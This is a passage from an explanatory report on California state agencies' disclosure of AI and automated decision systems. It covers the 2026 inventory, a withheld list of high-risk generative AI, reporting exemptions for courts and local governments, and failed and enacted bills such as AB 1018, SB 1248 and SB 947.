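- a health care funding portal that, according to the agency, does not use AI or data analytics to determine eligibility;
- the Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling".

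The rehabilitation department's explanation raises the most doubt. It wrote that its system uses only compilations of data, which the law excludes, but the system's name suggests analytics and modeling, which the law covers. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals but published only a short explanation for each, so outsiders can't check whether the rehabilitation department was right.

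Only two of the eight systems in the inventory, the cannabis analyzer and the discontinued job-application tool, are generative AI. (Turnitin's tool detects AI-written text but doesn't write any.) The cannabis analyzer sorts packages by whether they seem to follow the rules, and the job-application tool sorted applicants by whether they seemed qualified. A model that writes a paragraph for an employee is much more likely to stay out of the inventory, even if the employee relies on it just as heavily.

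### The projects Johnson found missing

Johnson listed four generative AI projects that did not appear in the second inventory:

- the tax department's call center assistant;
- a tool to support state employees who work on homelessness;
- Poppy, the state's general assistant for its employees;
- the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI provides to the California State University.

He presented these as gaps in what the public knows and did not accuse the agencies of breaking the law. Poppy and ChatGPT are particularly hard to fit into the inventory because agencies have to describe the decisions a system supports, and general assistants have no fixed purpose. A state employee might ask Poppy to shorten a memo and later to judge whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The second task would resemble the job-application tool, but the university could identify that tool easily because one campus had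 developed it for that purpose. An agency that doesn't know how its employees use a general assistant can't report the risky uses.

The homelessness project may deserve the closest look because housing is one of the law's six areas. Johnson did not describe how it works. If it only summarizes program rules for staff, the agency has a good argument for leaving it out of the inventory, but a tool that recommends who should get housing would belong there.

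## What can the public and lawmakers still not see?

### The withheld list

Under the 2023 order, agencies had to send the technology department a list of their high-risk uses of generative AI. In February 2024 the department's director, Bailey-Crimmins, told CalMatters that the agencies under the governor had reported none. When CalMatters later asked for the document, the department refused. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that Vitaliy Panych, the chief information security officer, had called sharing it an unnecessary security risk.

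It is hard to see how an empty list could help a hacker, but the list may not have stayed empty in the 15 months between the two statements. When Bailey-Crimmins spoke, the state was still collecting companies' proposals for the tax department's trial. By May 2025, it had signed full contracts for three generative AI tools.

The test for including a tool on the list had also changed. California's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, a chapter of the state's administrative manual in force since February 2025, ties inclusion to the tool's rating on the risk form. Personal or confidential data is enough for a "high" rating on the current form, so a tool could be on the list even if it plays no part in any decision.

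Panych's argument has some merit. A list that matches agencies with models and sensitive data would show an attacker where to start. Agencies also have to document their generative AI in their security plans, which no one would expect the state to publish. Even refusing to release an empty list can make sense, because if the department released empty lists and withheld the others, each refusal would reveal that the list had entries.

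However, the California Department of Technology published similar information in its June 2026 inventory of automated decision systems. It named the vendor of the employment department's fraud tool, listed criminal records and phone location among the tool's data, and mentioned that staff log in with multi-factor authentication. The technology department could presumably publish the generative AI list in the same form, or at least the number of entries.

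The refusal is not evidence that the state was hiding dangerous tools. The 2024 answer also depended on what agencies chose to report, so it does not prove that there were none.

There is no sign that the state has released the list since, and it is unclear whether legislators receive it. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) describes the list as "for annual reporting to the State legislature". But the manual only has agencies submit it to the department "upon request", and the two annual reports the department has published are about the inventory law. Officials may have confused the list with the inventory required by that law.

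### Who doesn't have to report

The inventory law's definition of "state agency", as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), leaves out the courts, the University of California and most boards, though it includes the parole board and the licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs. Local governments and school districts don't have to report either. Johnson pointed out that local agencies often use AI in policing and that teachers use it to grade papers.

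The nursing board has to report, but the State Bar, which licenses lawyers, is exempt. Johnson used the Bar as an example in May 2025, a month after its use of AI to write licensing exam questions caused a controversy. The exemption may matter less here than he implied, because software that writes exam questions doesn't score or classify anyone. The Bar could argue that the law wouldn't have covered it anyway.

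The same problem arises with the courts' newest tools. In June 2026 Johnson wrote that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties had begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, as a clerk would. He also cited CalMatters reporting from the month before, without naming the reporter, which found that most of the state's roughly 60 courts had adopted policies on generative AI. A draft order is closer to a recommendation about a person than an exam question is, but the courts never have to decide whether it counts as one.

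Courts also use tools that clearly produce scores. In September 2025, a policy leader in the judiciary warned lawmakers that a bill on automated decisions could cause the courts to lose their pretrial risk assessment tools, Johnson reported for CalMatters. The courts don't have to list these tools, although the prison system had to list its risk score.

The inventory published in June 2026 leaves out at least two important systems, even though the agencies involved have to report. One automatically admits qualified high school graduates to the California State University. The other determines eligibility for Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon had cited both as examples of automated decision systems at an April 2026 hearing, Melhado reported in the Sacramento Bee story *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails*.

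A reader of the inventory would not learn that either system exists, though there may be good legal reasons for leaving them out. The law covers only systems that assist or replace discretionary decisions, and a program that applies fixed eligibility rules may involve no discretion. County offices also handle Medi-Cal determinations, and counties are exempt.

### Zero systems, hundreds of millions of dollars

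In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed that state agencies assess the risks of algorithms that can make a "consequential decision" about someone's life. According to Johnson's May 2025 story, appropriations committee staff analyzed the proposal three times and concluded that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. Yet the agencies had just reported that they had no high-risk systems.

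An anonymous source familiar with the analyses told Johnson that both things could not be true, and thought somebody was lying. "They're talking out of both sides of their mouth here," said the source, who saw little difference between a high-risk system in the inventory and a consequential decision in the bill.

The people who wrote the analyses did not respond to Johnson. Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told him, "I can't fully explain that," and suggested that agencies might be considering future systems. Mulligan, the Berkeley law professor, also thought the estimates could reflect future plans.

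Future systems are only a partial explanation, because the inventory law also covers proposed systems. A plan definite enough for someone to estimate its cost should probably have been on the list.

Costs to courts and local agencies explain more. In 2025, legislative staff found that Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars across state agencies, local agencies and the courts. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, put the cost to the state at up to $300 million a year. If the courts accounted for most of that, the bill could have been very expensive even if state agencies had no such systems. It is unclear whether the 2024 estimates had a similar breakdown.

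The August 2026 text of AB 1018 defines an automated decision system in almost the same way as the inventory law, which supports the source's view. But the bill named more areas, including insurance and government benefits. An agency that treated the inventory law's six areas as a complete list would have found fewer systems to report.

The six systems reported in 2026 suggest that the original count of zero was too low. But if assessments cost $200 million a year, as estimated, that would be more than $33 million for each of the six. Unless most of that money was for courts and local agencies, either the estimates were far too high or state agencies use many more systems than they have reported.

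The accusation of lying goes further than the evidence. Legislative staff wrote the cost analyses and agencies answered the survey, and Johnson did not show that the same people supplied both numbers. Bauer-Kahan said in August 2025 that the estimates surprised her, because CalMatters had reported that state agencies made little use of automated decision systems. She was treating the count that Johnson had doubted as a reason to expect her bill to cost little.

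### Two bills that failed

The 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them. People could have appealed, and had errors corrected within 30 days. Developers would have had to test their systems for bias. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a UC Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told Johnson that people can't contest a decision if they don't know a system was involved. But she questioned whether state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

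The Assembly passed AB 1018 by a vote of 50–16. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) lists TechEquity Action and the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) as the bill's sponsors. It had more than 70 opponents. Hospitals and Kaiser Permanente, the state's largest health care provider, argued that it would hurt patient care and raise costs. Business groups objected to its general language and the expense of complying. Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill in September 2025 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and the opponents.

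A weaker version of the bill came back in August 2026. It dropped the impact assessments and outside audits, according to the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The council still opposed the bill, saying it would expose companies to lawsuits and add to a patchwork of state and federal rules.

State and local agencies would still have had to give notice. Under the August 28 text on GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) page, an agency that turned someone down would have had 30 days to explain the system's role in the decision. The person could then have asked which personal characteristics the system measured and appealed the decision. But the bill exempted generative AI that isn't intended or advertised for profiling people in such decisions, so it probably wouldn't have covered the tax assistant or Poppy.

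The last action in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* record is from August 30, when the bill was ready for a Senate floor vote. The two-year session ended without that vote, so the bill died.

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1248, applied only to state agencies. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 1248* (2026), it would have barred them from using automated systems as the sole basis for adverse decisions about services. An agency could have approved an application automatically, but it could not have rejected one based only on a system's output. Johnson described the bill more broadly in June 2026, as a ban on using automated systems as the sole basis for decisions. The bill would also have required agencies to verify the accuracy of their systems.

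Cabaldon argued that agencies would use these systems whether or not lawmakers set rules for them. "The train is already running," he said. Several unions opposed his bill, including SEIU California, which had sponsored AB 1018. Its lobbyist, Beth Malinowski, shared his concerns about bias and due process. But she told senators that he had not consulted enough people, and that the bill could interfere with contract talks between Newsom's administration and SEIU Local 1000, the state workers' union. Cabaldon said he did not intend to interfere.

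The privacy committee passed SB 1248 9–0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). That day, the Senate and Assembly appropriations committees acted on 978 bills. *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026), from the county association RCRC, describes the held bills as "effectively dead" for the session.

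### What agencies do have to disclose

Californians have some right to know when they are dealing with generative AI. Senate Bill 896 requires agencies to include a disclaimer in messages they generate with it. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.66*, a letter or email needs a prominent notice at the start, a chatbot must show one throughout the conversation, and audio needs a spoken one.

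The statute should cover AskCA, the state's public chatbot. It probably doesn't cover the tax department's call center assistant, because a human agent speaks to the caller. The administrative manual goes further than the statute, requiring a disclosure on all content that generative AI "created or substantially altered" and a way to opt out and speak to a real person. On a strict reading, an agent who reads out the assistant's draft should tell the caller that AI produced it, but it is unclear whether agents do.

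The disclaimer also doesn't help people flagged by fraud software, because the rule covers generated messages, not scores. AB 2412, a 2026 bill to amend the rule, stalled in June when its author canceled the final committee hearing, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026).

Agencies that develop their own generative AI for public use had to post a summary of its training data by January 1, 2026. The summary can help outsiders look for gaps or bias in the data, but it doesn't show how the agency uses the system.

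The state's inventory law does not apply to cities, but Johnson reported in June 2026 that San Jose and San Francisco had recently released their first AI inventories. In the same story, he announced that CalMatters was compiling an inventory of automated decision systems in state and local government, and asked readers to tell him about any they knew of. Its inventory could reveal systems that agencies left out or didn't have to report, but CalMatters has no legal power to make an agency complete a survey.

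### The September 2026 laws and the next governor

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that Newsom signed several bills protecting workers from AI on September 30, 2026, his last day to act on the session's bills. One was SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate its output and must notify the worker, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

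If state agencies count as employers under the law, their staff will have these protections too. But SB 947 covers decisions about workers, so it doesn't give people who apply to the state for benefits or licenses the notice and appeals in AB 1018 or the human check in SB 1248.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could rescind the 2023 order and the 2026 procurement order without a vote of the Legislature, but it is unclear whether the next governor plans to. The withheld list is especially vulnerable because the manual's section on it cites only the 2023 order as authority. The inventory law and the disclaimer rule would remain in force because they are statutes. The third inventory is due on January 1, 2027.
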